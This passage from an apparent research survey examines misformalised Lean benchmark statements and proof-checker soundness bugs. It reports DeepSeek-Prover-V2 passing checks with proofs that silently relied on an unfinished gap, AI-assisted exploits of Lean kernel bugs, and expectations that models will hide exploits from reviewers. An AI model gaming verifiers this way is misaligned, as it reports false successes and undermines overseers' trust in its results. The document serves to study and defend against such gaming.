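A formal statement can also make a different claim from the one intended. Another FormalMath problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers, and claims that M is a subset of N. This is true because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 1 − 4 = 0. The formula then gives 5 when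 b is 1, 2 or 3, and N becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. The formal claim is false because M still contains 2, and N is instead a subset of M.

Nobody can prove this last statement, but a system that also gets credit for disproofs can score an easy success on it.

### A minimal period that included zero

An earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, contained a vacuous theorem that was harder to spot. The problem, from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is *ubiquitous* if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in W. The task is to show that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

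The Lean version expressed "minimal period N" as two hypotheses that cannot both hold: that W has period N, and that W does not have period N′ for any natural number N′ less than N.

1. W has period p if moving p places along the word always leads to the same letter.
2. Moving 0 places always leads to the same letter, so every word has period 0.
3. N is greater than 2ⁿ and therefore greater than 0, so the second hypothesis applies to N′ = 0.
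4. By that hypothesis, W does not have period 0, which contradicts line 2.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the theorem can be proved without any argument about ubiquitous words. Requiring N′ to be positive removes the contradiction, and later versions of the benchmark no longer contain it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean's ordinary simplifier can prove that every word has period 0. A prover would therefore need little search to find this flaw.

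Unlike the contradiction that MaLARea found, this one is confined to a single theorem. Adding the theorem to a library would do no harm, because applying it requires a word that satisfies its impossible hypotheses. But the method of deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses works on every vacuous theorem, so a learned guide could reuse it. How much the guide gains depends on how many vacuous theorems its training set contains.

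### An audit of five benchmarks

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, FormalMath, CombiBench, ProofNet (371 problems from undergraduate textbooks) and ProverBench (325 problems, most of them from textbooks and tutorials). Other researchers had ported and corrected some of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in all.

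The auditors wrote programs that search Lean statements for common hazards. When a program finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero and reports a finding if it fails. Three stricter checkers look for counterexamples, for hypotheses that cannot all hold, and for axioms or gaps. The programs reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the statement is unprovable or vacuous. (One sentence of the paper gives 399, but the figures in its table add up to 398.) The table shows some of the versions.

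| Version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's port, later version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
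| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The ratio of 4,833 to 10,318 (47 per cent) is not an error rate, because one statement can produce several findings. The audit also counts many problems several times. It includes seven versions of miniF2F, two of which contain identical Lean statements, and both the whole of FormalMath and a subset of it.

Most findings are only warnings. The program may flag a safe division because it does not recognise how the statement rules out a zero divisor. When a language model reread the surrounding code, it dismissed 35 per cent of ProverBench's warnings, none of which the auditors had confirmed. In Yang's port of miniF2F, the number of findings rose from 79 to 135 between the two versions while the number of certified defects fell from 13 to 6, so the number of findings is a poor measure of the statements' quality.

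The certified defects are more serious, but their total is also hard to interpret because about half of them seem to be one kind of defect in one dataset. More than half are in ProverBench, where a single checker, the one for axioms and gaps, reported 199 findings.

The counts also do not set an upper limit on the number of errors, because the programs read only the Lean code and cannot detect that half of an Olympiad problem is missing. The auditors tried language models for this, using 92 already labelled problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct, so a person would still have to review a long list.

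### How corrections change the scores

To see how defects affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The defects had lowered the scores because the unprovable problems still counted toward the total.

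Weak statements inflate provers' scores. ProofNet# restores content that the original ProofNet had dropped from some problems, and the provers the auditors tested solved fewer problems after these repairs.

The 20 problems are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how large either effect is across a whole benchmark. They do show that a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound, because the two effects can partly cancel out. Correcting the statements could also reverse the ranking of two provers if one is better at finding easy proofs of weak statements and the other is better at solving the intended problems.

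### Erdős Problem 124

Someone already knows the answer to a competition problem and roughly how hard the proof should be. There is no such basis for comparison with an open problem, so a proof that exploits a misstatement can be mistaken for a discovery.

By December 2025, Thomas Bloom's website listed more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Formal Conjectures contains Lean versions of many of them. In *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025), Boris Alexeev recalls starting Harmonic's prover Aristotle on several open problems one night in late November and waking to an email reporting that it had solved Problem 124. Aristotle's task was to settle the Formal Conjectures statement of the problem as written.

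Alexeev checked the proof and looked into doubts about the statement. Other people were doing the same in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, where Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right. A few hours later, Bloom explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

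The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and Alexeev writes that it still seems to be open. In 1997 Erdős restated the problem in two collections with different hypotheses. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős omitted a key hypothesis. The omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, a known test for whether every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms of a given sequence. Bloom compared this version's difficulty to that of a competition problem and doubted that many people had ever tried to solve it.

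Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation and write that Aristotle succeeded by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, but Bloom calls the Lean theorem a correct formalisation of a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. They disagree mostly about whether "the problem" means the published text or the idea behind it. In the Formal Conjectures scheme, an error of this kind would count as an error in the source, not the translation.

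Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the 1996 version and miswrote it, but he also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution. He took this as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant the 1997 version as he wrote it.

The Lean version did contain a separate mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis normally makes a theorem weaker, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof never used this one. The proof still works without it, so the mistake did not weaken the result.

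Aristotle therefore solved a problem that Erdős had published as open, but it did not resolve the 1996 conjecture. The website has since changed its statement of Problem 124.

### How often open problems fall to a misstatement

In a larger experiment in 2026, the proof-search agent AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures and settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that these nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously resolved.

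The answer to one of the other three problems depends on the definition of "density", a measure of what share of the whole numbers a set takes up. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remains open. For another problem, the agent settled two of the three parts. For the third problem, it settled only a variant, though Erdős had posed that too. These are not necessarily errors in the Lean code, but counting nine problems as solved would overstate the result.

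Weakening a statement helps a prover only if the task is to prove it. For Problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker variant of the original claim. This establishes more than disproving the original would have, because if the weaker claim is false, the stronger one must be too.

Evidence conflicts on how many such successes depend on misstatements. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people who inspect the proofs and disproofs that provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produce across the collection mainly find misformalisations. *h1* (2026) lists eight open problems from the collection that a prover of the same name has proved, but two of them, both conjectures about graphs, first needed corrected statements. By contrast, *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human review of 44 conjectures about integer sequences, all settled by the team behind AlphaProof Nexus, found no misformalisation.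 This is more reassuring than a clean random sample of the same size, because conjectures made easy by misstatement should be among the first to be settled. The paper still says it is likely that some conjectures in the full set are misformalised.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in the provers' ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 open problems are misstated in ways that make them easy to settle, and a prover settles all 20. If it can settle only 1 per cent of the correctly stated problems, it solves about 10 of those, and two thirds of its successes are due to misstatements. If a better prover settles 20 per cent of the correctly stated problems, the share falls to about 9 per cent on the same collection. A low rate of misstatement can therefore account for most successes on very hard problems, and reviewers should expect this most from provers that are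 only beginning to solve them.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to rule out easy readings in advance when they built a benchmark of 68 conjectures based on Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Where a problem had several readings, Bloom chose the one closest to the problem's spirit, which was usually the hardest, and he checked every statement that a program had translated into Lean. Under the benchmark's standard budget, GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and four other models settled none. These low scores do not show that misstatements explain earlier successes, because Bloom also selected the problems for their difficulty.

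### Stumbling on a flaw and seeking one out

Describing Aristotle as "exploiting" a weak formulation could mean that an ordinary search for a proof happened to lead through a misstatement, or that its search favours flaws over the intended argument. The second is more worrying, because such a prover would find flaws that ordinary search misses.

Problem 124 looks like stumbling. Aristotle received one statement and found a short proof of a kind that it was already known to manage.

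Two other cases that Alexeev describes are less clear. The Lean version of Problem 480 required m to be nonzero instead of n. Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this error and on one of Lean's conventions for undefined values. For Problem 56, two mathematicians had found a counterexample in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their proof, Aristotle produced a trivial counterexample with parameters like 2, because the conjecture lacked a hypothesis that mathematicians had left implicit. Aristotle had replaced the known argument with a simpler one that met the same formal goal, but any search that tries small numbers first would do this, whether or not training had biased it towards flaws.

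Outcomes alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Running a prover on a faulty statement and on its correction shows whether the proof depended on the flaw, but not how the prover found it. Records of the search on sound statements would be more informative. A prover that seeks flaws should try to derive contradictions from the hypotheses, or test zero and other extreme cases, even when these attempts fail. If such attempts became more frequent after training on a set with many vacuous theorems, but not after training on a clean set, the training would be the likely cause. Alexeev's account describes what Aristotle found but not how it searched, so it can't settle the question for Problems 480 and 56.

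The written reasoning of language models is another kind of evidence. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its reading of the Olympics premise would make the theorem trivial. This is closer to seeking out a flaw than anything in Alexeev's account, though it is a single remark.

Even if a prover clearly had a habit of testing extreme cases, that would not be a fault in itself, since mathematicians do the same to check whether a conjecture is worth their time. The habit does harm when the result counts as a solution and nobody learns that the statement was defective.

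In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow recommends deciding in advance which kind of adversary a check must withstand. He distinguishes a state that tries to deceive from an AI model without malicious intent that is good at exploiting subtle bugs. Jason Rute, who began the discussion, notes that an exploit could be as simple as placing inconsistent variables before a theorem. As of December 2025, he considered such cases rare.

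### Training on misformalised statements

A misformalised statement may still be useful for training a prover, even if it is useless as a test. Training requires a large supply of statements, and it may not matter whether they match their sources. The Olympiad inequality without its second half is still a real inequality. To disprove the faulty claim about M and N, a prover has to show that 2 belongs to one set and not to the other, which is correct reasoning about natural numbers as Lean defines them. In both cases the kernel accepts only valid proofs, so the prover learns no false mathematics. Discarding every doubtful statement would also require a great deal of human review.

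This argument is strong for statements that are weaker than intended or simply different, but less convincing for vacuous ones. Training on many vacuous theorems repeatedly rewards a prover for one technique, deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses. Provers need this technique, since many proofs divide into cases and dismiss the impossible ones, but the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that training would amplify such a shared shortcut. The shortcut in that experiment led to wrong answers, however, whereas the proofs here are valid. Researchers could measure the harm by training one prover on faithful statements and another on a mixture of faithful and unfaithful ones, then comparing them on carefully checked problems.

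Maintainers of the collections also benefit when provers expose misstatements. Contributors to Formal Conjectures write small test theorems for new definitions, and the collection now contains 2,144 of these tests. AlphaProof also attempts new submissions before the maintainers accept them, and a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement.

Sometimes the rereading improves the original problem. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values f(n) that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state this in Lean showed that it needed more hypotheses. One such hypothesis excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the (k − 2)th power of the same prime, because the answer is then trivially no. The website's informal statement now includes these hypotheses.

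## Proof checkers that accept invalid proofs

A faithful formal statement is of little use if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof of it. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and so did a second, independently written checker. The disproof relied on a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in the second checker.

A false success can occur even when the kernel is working correctly, because a proof goes through several programs and "accepted" can mean different things depending on which program reports it.

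### From a written proof to "accepted"

In Lean, the main stages are these.

1. The front end reads the text and expands it into a complete low-level expression, filling in the types and arguments that the author left out.
2. Tactics, which are commands such as "simplify", build parts of that expression.
3. The kernel checks the finished expression.
4. Independent checkers can repeat the kernel's work on an exported copy.

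The compiler turns Lean functions into machine code so that they can run as programs. It matters to a proof only if the proof relies on the result of running one of those programs.

The kernel should catch any mistake in the first two stages. But the front end also produces the errors, warnings and tick marks that people and harnesses read, and the kernel does not check those.

Lean also lets users extend the front end with programs called metaprograms, which mathematicians use to add notation and new tactics. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026), an essay by the practitioners Max and Thomas, points out that a metaprogram can change what the word "theorem" does in a file, or run arbitrary code while Lean reads it. A metaprogram can also pass a definition directly to the kernel without the front end's usual checks. Some of the cheats in the LongCat run interfered with the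 front end in this way.

### A gap without a warning

Lean's tactic `apply?` searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal and suggests it to the user. If it cannot finish the goal, it leaves a gap, as `sorry` does. Lean fills such gaps with an axiom called `sorryAx` and normally warns about them. Under certain conditions, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning when `apply?` left a gap.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, produced proofs that depended on this bug. DeepSeek's own results reportedly contained three, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. On the day of the model's release, Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, discussed its PutnamBench score of 49 problems. Tsoukalas called the score a huge improvement and asked DeepSeek for the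 proofs so that he could validate them before adding the model to the leaderboard.

The kernel correctly accepted a proof from a declared axiom, but two checks were missing. The front end gave no warning, and the harness did not list the axioms behind each theorem, which would have included sorryAx.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, an audit published in August 2026, Vamshi and Yang applied that second check to three provers, including the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's. They first flagged as suspicious any proof with features that DeepSeek had associated with the exploit, namely `apply?` and certain lemmas about cardinal numbers. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that had compiled, flagged or not, and rejected only those whose list included `sorryAx`. If a rejected proof had also been flagged, they removed the suspicious feature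 and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

The experiments compared two ways of using each prover. In the first, the model writes whole proofs independently. In the second, a tree search proposes intermediate steps in plain language, tries several proofs under each, and returns more often to steps that earned high rewards. Part of the reward is the share of proof attempts that Lean accepted. The table shows how many of 659 PutnamBench problems DeepSeek's model solved.

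| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Relied on sorryAx | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Between 31 and 44 per cent of the apparent solutions were invalid. With whole-proof generation, quadrupling the number of attempts raised the number of apparent solutions by five but the number of valid ones by only one. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appeared to beat another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, by 44 problems to 36, but after the audit it trailed by 25 to 36.

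Tree search produced more of the invalid proofs, but Vamshi and Yang do not attribute this to the search. The figures support their caution, since the share of proofs that were invalid at 128 attempts was nearly the same with both methods. An invalid proof raises the value of the step above it, which draws the search back there. This cannot increase the number of problems with a false success, because the first false success already marks the problem as solved, but it could have used up attempts that might otherwise have found valid proofs.

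In this audit, neither of the other two provers produced a proof that depended on sorryAx, although their developers had also trained them with Lean's verdicts as a reward. The model that used the exploit oddly combined `apply?` with lemmas about cardinal numbers, which suggests that training reinforced this habit. But Vamshi and Yang examined finished models, so their results do not show when the habit arose.

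Upgrading Lean did not remove the problem either. Vamshi and Yang ran their tests on version 4.15.0 and found that proofs with the `apply?` pattern still depended on sorryAx. The model had no success with the exploit on two sets of physics problems, and Vamshi and Yang suggest that it did not know physics well enough to write the surrounding Lean code.

### Compiled code that disagrees with its definition

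Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem, whose real proof is enormous. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. Lean has both a logical definition of this function, which proofs can reason about, and compiled code for it, which runs faster. The two should always agree, but here they did not. Because Lean allows a proof to use the result of running compiled code, a proof could combine the two conflicting answers into a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

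The bug was a missing check that the compiled function matched its definition. Trail of Bits stresses that the bug was not in the kernel. When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean records this as an extra axiom, so a harness can reject such proofs. The bug affects every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in the first test release of 4.34.0.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Listing the axioms would not have shown that the Collatz proof was invalid, because it depended on no suspicious ones. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually leads to 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

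On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with help from an AI model, that appeared to prove the opposite. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. An hour later, a team led by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, proposed a fix. The fix is in version 4.32.2, which the release notes date to the same day (Lean, 2026). De Moura later explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

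Brossard (2026) demonstrated a soundness bug in Lean 4's kernel by building a proof that 0 = 1. A tool that replays finished proofs through Lean's kernel also accepted the proof, because the tool ran the same kernel and so repeated the mistake. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, dated 2 August, Brossard wrote that no stable release yet had the fix, but Lean's notes contradict this.

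The kernel's bug involved type definitions. Programmers define an *inductive* type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, a tree could consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested* because the new type, tree, appears inside another type, list. The kernel handles the nesting by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a list that holds only trees, and working with that instead.

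Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which is not used to build their elements. For example, a type of lengths might carry the label "metres" or "feet" while each element stores only a number. When such a type appeared in a nested definition, the auxiliary type omitted the phantom parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A malicious file could supply an expression that broke Lean's typing rules and then use it to prove False.

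Lean's front end does check that place and would have rejected the expression, so the exploit needed a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the error an implementation bug rather than a hole in Lean's underlying theory, since the rules required the check that the kernel omitted.

The independent checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The version that accepted Kumar's file was about a week old. It checked the phantom parameter but lacked a different check. An expression that takes a component out of a structure, such as the first element of a pair, records the expected type of structure, and this version did not verify that record. It therefore wrongly accepted the expression that Kumar's file contained in the place that Lean's kernel ignored.

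A second checker gives less protection against a deliberate search for exploits than against accidental errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million. If their mistakes are independent, only one invalid proof in a trillion gets past both. That calculation applies to proofs that are wrong by chance. Someone trying to fool both checkers needs only one such proof, and can write one that combines a bug in each checker, as the Collatz proof did. Finding two bugs and a way to combine them is still harder than finding one.

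### What had the model been asked to do?

Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed, about a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean. According to de Moura's postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that two people could have found the nanoda bug independently at about the same time because models strong enough to find it had recently become available.

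If the model did use the report, it probably read it online, since the report is likely too recent to have been in its training data. A record of the session could show whether it did. If so, the exploit would be less impressive, because combining a published bug with a new one takes less skill than discovering both.

Whether the case counts as specification gaming depends on what Kumar asked the model to do, which is unknown. If he asked it to settle the Collatz conjecture and it exploited the kernel instead, it satisfied the literal task in a way he had not intended. If he asked for an invalid proof that Lean would accept, it did what he wanted, so the case would not count.

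The best available evidence suggests that the exploit was a deliberate demonstration. In a comment on the essay about soundness bugs, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicise his new company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped to write and that has itself been proved correct. Lean's release notes also credit Kumar with discovering the bug. But Max was not describing his own work, and the notes may credit Kumar only because his file was the first to contain the exploit. Neither source shows what part the model played.

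The Collatz file is therefore good evidence that a person using an AI model could get a false proof past two checkers, but not yet that a model did so when asked for a real proof.

### Deliberate hunts for kernel bugs

In other cases, the researchers were clearly looking for bugs. In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for ways of proving False in proof assistants. The search yielded seven such proofs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Brossard lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected by the bug behind the Collatz proof, so that bug already existed at the time and the search missed it.

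In July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.32.1, which Lean (2026) released on 22 July, fixes it. A finished definition or theorem must not contain a *free variable*, a placeholder that has meaning only inside a larger argument. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* declarations, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. It already made the missing check in two similar places.

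A metaprogram can exploit this bug only if it runs in the same process as the kernel, where it shares the kernel's memory. According to Lean's notes, a malicious program in that position already has more direct ways to make the system accept an invalid proof, so the bug gave attackers no new capability.

In both hunts, the models did what their users wanted. The hunts show that models are capable of finding and exploiting flaws in proof checkers, but specification gaming also requires that the system exploit the flaw instead of doing the task it was given. DeepSeek's model did this with `apply?`, a much simpler bug than those in the two hunts.

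OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that some of them were discovered because a model exploited them during training, not because researchers were looking for them. It can be hard to tell from the outside how a bug was found, and the paper asks readers who know to come forward. The training records would settle the question by showing whether the first proof to use each bug came from an attempt at an ordinary theorem.

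Brossard reports that by August, after the Collatz bug, de Moura had written that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting errors in kernels.

### What comparator can and cannot check

In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that comparator, the tool the Lean manual recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was a beta version at best, and he wondered whether anyone used it. Half a year later, Lean's release notes classified kernel bugs by whether they affected comparator users.

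Comparator's protection depends on limiting what leaves the isolated environment in which it rebuilds a proof. The environment writes out the definitions, theorems and proofs as a plain text file, which contains expressions but no program that Lean could run. Comparator reads this file in a separate process and never loads the untrusted compiled files, so a metaprogram can run arbitrary code inside the environment but not in the process that reads the file.

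Comparator stops Hulin's exploit because that exploit needs a program running beside the kernel. It does not stop the Collatz exploit, in which the metaprogram only has to create a malformed definition. The definition is ordinary data, so it remains intact when transferred to the text file, and a kernel with the bug then accepts it.

A review of the kernel over the following two weeks found more problems. Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related parts in version 4.33.0, dated 10 August. Five of them, including the fixes for the Collatz and Hulin bugs, correct definite soundness errors. The table describes these five.

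| Where the error was | Could an exploit pass comparator? |
|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | No |
| Phantom parameters in nested types (the Collatz bug) | Yes |
| Recognising types that may turn out to be propositions | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | No |
| The system that divides Lean code into modules | No |

Another change corrects a possible soundness error, and most of the rest are precautions. One precaution makes the kernel compare the structure names recorded in expressions that extract a component. The old version of nanoda had failed to verify this kind of record. To catch the errors that could pass comparator, Lean's notes recommend also running an external checker such as nanoda.

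### Many kernels or a smaller one

The Lean FRO addresses such bugs by having many kernels. A June 2026 presentation (Lean, 2026) lists the official kernel, written in C++, and three others: nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can write another and submit it to a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena. When two kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement reveals a bug in at least one of them that neither would have exposed alone.

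The Arena tests each kernel on files for which the right verdict is known. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports the results of one Rust kernel, which took about 37 minutes to accept Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Kiota computes certain properties of definitions itself rather than copying them from the exported file. A checker that copies these properties also copies any mistakes the exporter made in them.

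De Moura thinks the Collatz case supports this approach, since the fake proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs and a current version of nanoda would have rejected it. But users have to keep every checker up to date, because attackers can learn from each published fix how to exploit the old version. The kernels also have to actually be independent. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code, so running both would have added no protection against it.

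Paulson draws a different lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He says he does not mean to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do. He observes that the systems that seem to need everything in the kernel are those that store proofs as objects, as Lean and Rocq do.

Isabelle and its relatives define inductive types outside the kernel, which in HOL Light has about 500 lines. When a user defines a type of trees, a separate program constructs it from simpler existing types and then proves that it behaves like a type of trees. The kernel checks those proofs like any others. If the program has a bug, some proof fails and the user gets an error message. Lean's kernel instead adds the new type and its laws directly, so a bug at this point can make a false statement provable.

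The repairs in version 4.33.0 give some support to Paulson's objection, because two of the five definite errors were in the handling of nested types, which Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. The repairs do not show that a smaller kernel would have prevented the other three.

Lean's design also has advantages. Its kernel can evaluate recursive functions, which makes many proofs by calculation short, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step with separate inferences. The FRO's strategy of using many kernels is possible only because Lean stores complete proofs. Having a kernel do less is compatible with that strategy, since such a kernel is easier to reimplement.

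As a compromise, Breitner has begun work on lean-inductive-models, a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions after the user has defined them. A checker for a simpler logic, ideally one that has been proved correct, could then validate the translation. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove lean4lean correct, and nested types are among the last parts left to cover. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, notes that another obstacle is the lack of a written mathematical specification for Lean's full type theory, so in difficult cases the rules are whatever the kernel accepts.

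### Would experts notice?

In the Collatz case, review was a further defence after the checkers. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention, and Max writes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's file, including Claude, could find the cheat. He and Thomas have bet $256 on whether this will remain true. Max wins if, within a year of their essay, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

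Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating. Max thinks capable models will hide their exploits well enough to deceive reviewers, because code can be very hard for people to read. Thomas worries about exploits buried in very large amounts of code but thinks they tend to be brittle. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz file passed the kernel, but it causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean text and has the front end read it again, or tries to inspect it in the editor. Experts can automate such tests and run them on every definition in a suspicious file.

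Thomas's argument is strongest for bugs in the kernel, because a proof that exploits one has to contain something abnormal. He admits he has considered misstated theorems less closely. A proof of a misstated theorem can pass all his tests, because none of its expressions are abnormal.

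## How these cases relate to reward hacking and proxy optimisation

False axioms, misstated theorems and faulty checkers can all cause software to record a success for a learned prover when there is no valid proof of the intended statement. The number of recorded successes is a *proxy*, a measure that a system optimises in place of the goal it stands for. Some research findings on how proxies fail in robotics, games and chatbots also apply to provers.

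Specification gaming is usually defined as meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose, a definition that comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In one of their examples, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They see the underlying problem as a "failure of abstraction", because the task rested on a false assumption about the simulator's physics. Sledgehammer's compact translations also rested on the assumption that the facts sent to a prover would rarely contradict one another once their types were removed. This assumption held when a simple filter chose the facts but failed when a learner chose them.

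Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification. By that standard, a flawed encoding makes the task misspecified, even if "find a proof" is the right instruction.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do, which here means a trained prover. Write J_proxy(π) for the score that policy π can expect on the proxy and J_goal(π) for its expected score on the true goal. The proxy is *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ with

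J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_goal(π) > J_goal(π′).

The proxy and the goal rank two policies in opposite orders. Here are three hypothetical provers, each tested on the same 100 problems.

| Prover | Accepted proofs (proxy) | Valid proofs of the intended statement (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 100 | 5 |

Replacing A with B improves both scores. Replacing B with C adds 40 accepted proofs but loses 50 valid ones, so the proxy is hackable. If A and B were the only provers available, the proxy would be unhackable, even though five of B's proofs are spurious. Hackability therefore depends on what the available provers can do, so a better search method can make a proxy hackable even if the proxy stays the same.

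The two LongCat models are a real example, if we treat the syntax-tree comparison as the measure of validity. The cheating model produced more proofs that passed the original checks than the repaired model did, but fewer that also passed the comparison.

The definition does not cover cases where the proxy score rises and the goal score stays the same. If prover C had kept B's 55 valid proofs and added 45 spurious ones, the two measures would not have disagreed about the order. This matters for a system like MaLARea, which keeps its old proofs. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 problems, the system's stock of valid proofs stayed at 60 while its recorded successes rose from 65 to 1,000. But if we ran the final guide afresh on all 1,000 problems, it would probably prove nearly all of them from the contradiction, including the 60 it once solved properly. The definition therefore applies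 to the guide, which got worse, but not to the stock, which did not.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, when a system may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the goal does or one of the two measures is constant. A variation on the table shows why. Suppose we replace C with a prover that has 80 accepted proofs, 60 of them valid. The proxy and the goal now rank the provers in the same order. But if we pick a prover at random for each problem, using A with probability 0.49 and the new prover with probability 0.51, this mixture gets an average of 60.4 accepted proofs and 50.2 valid ones, assuming the problems are all alike. It scores higher than B on the proxy but lower on the goal.

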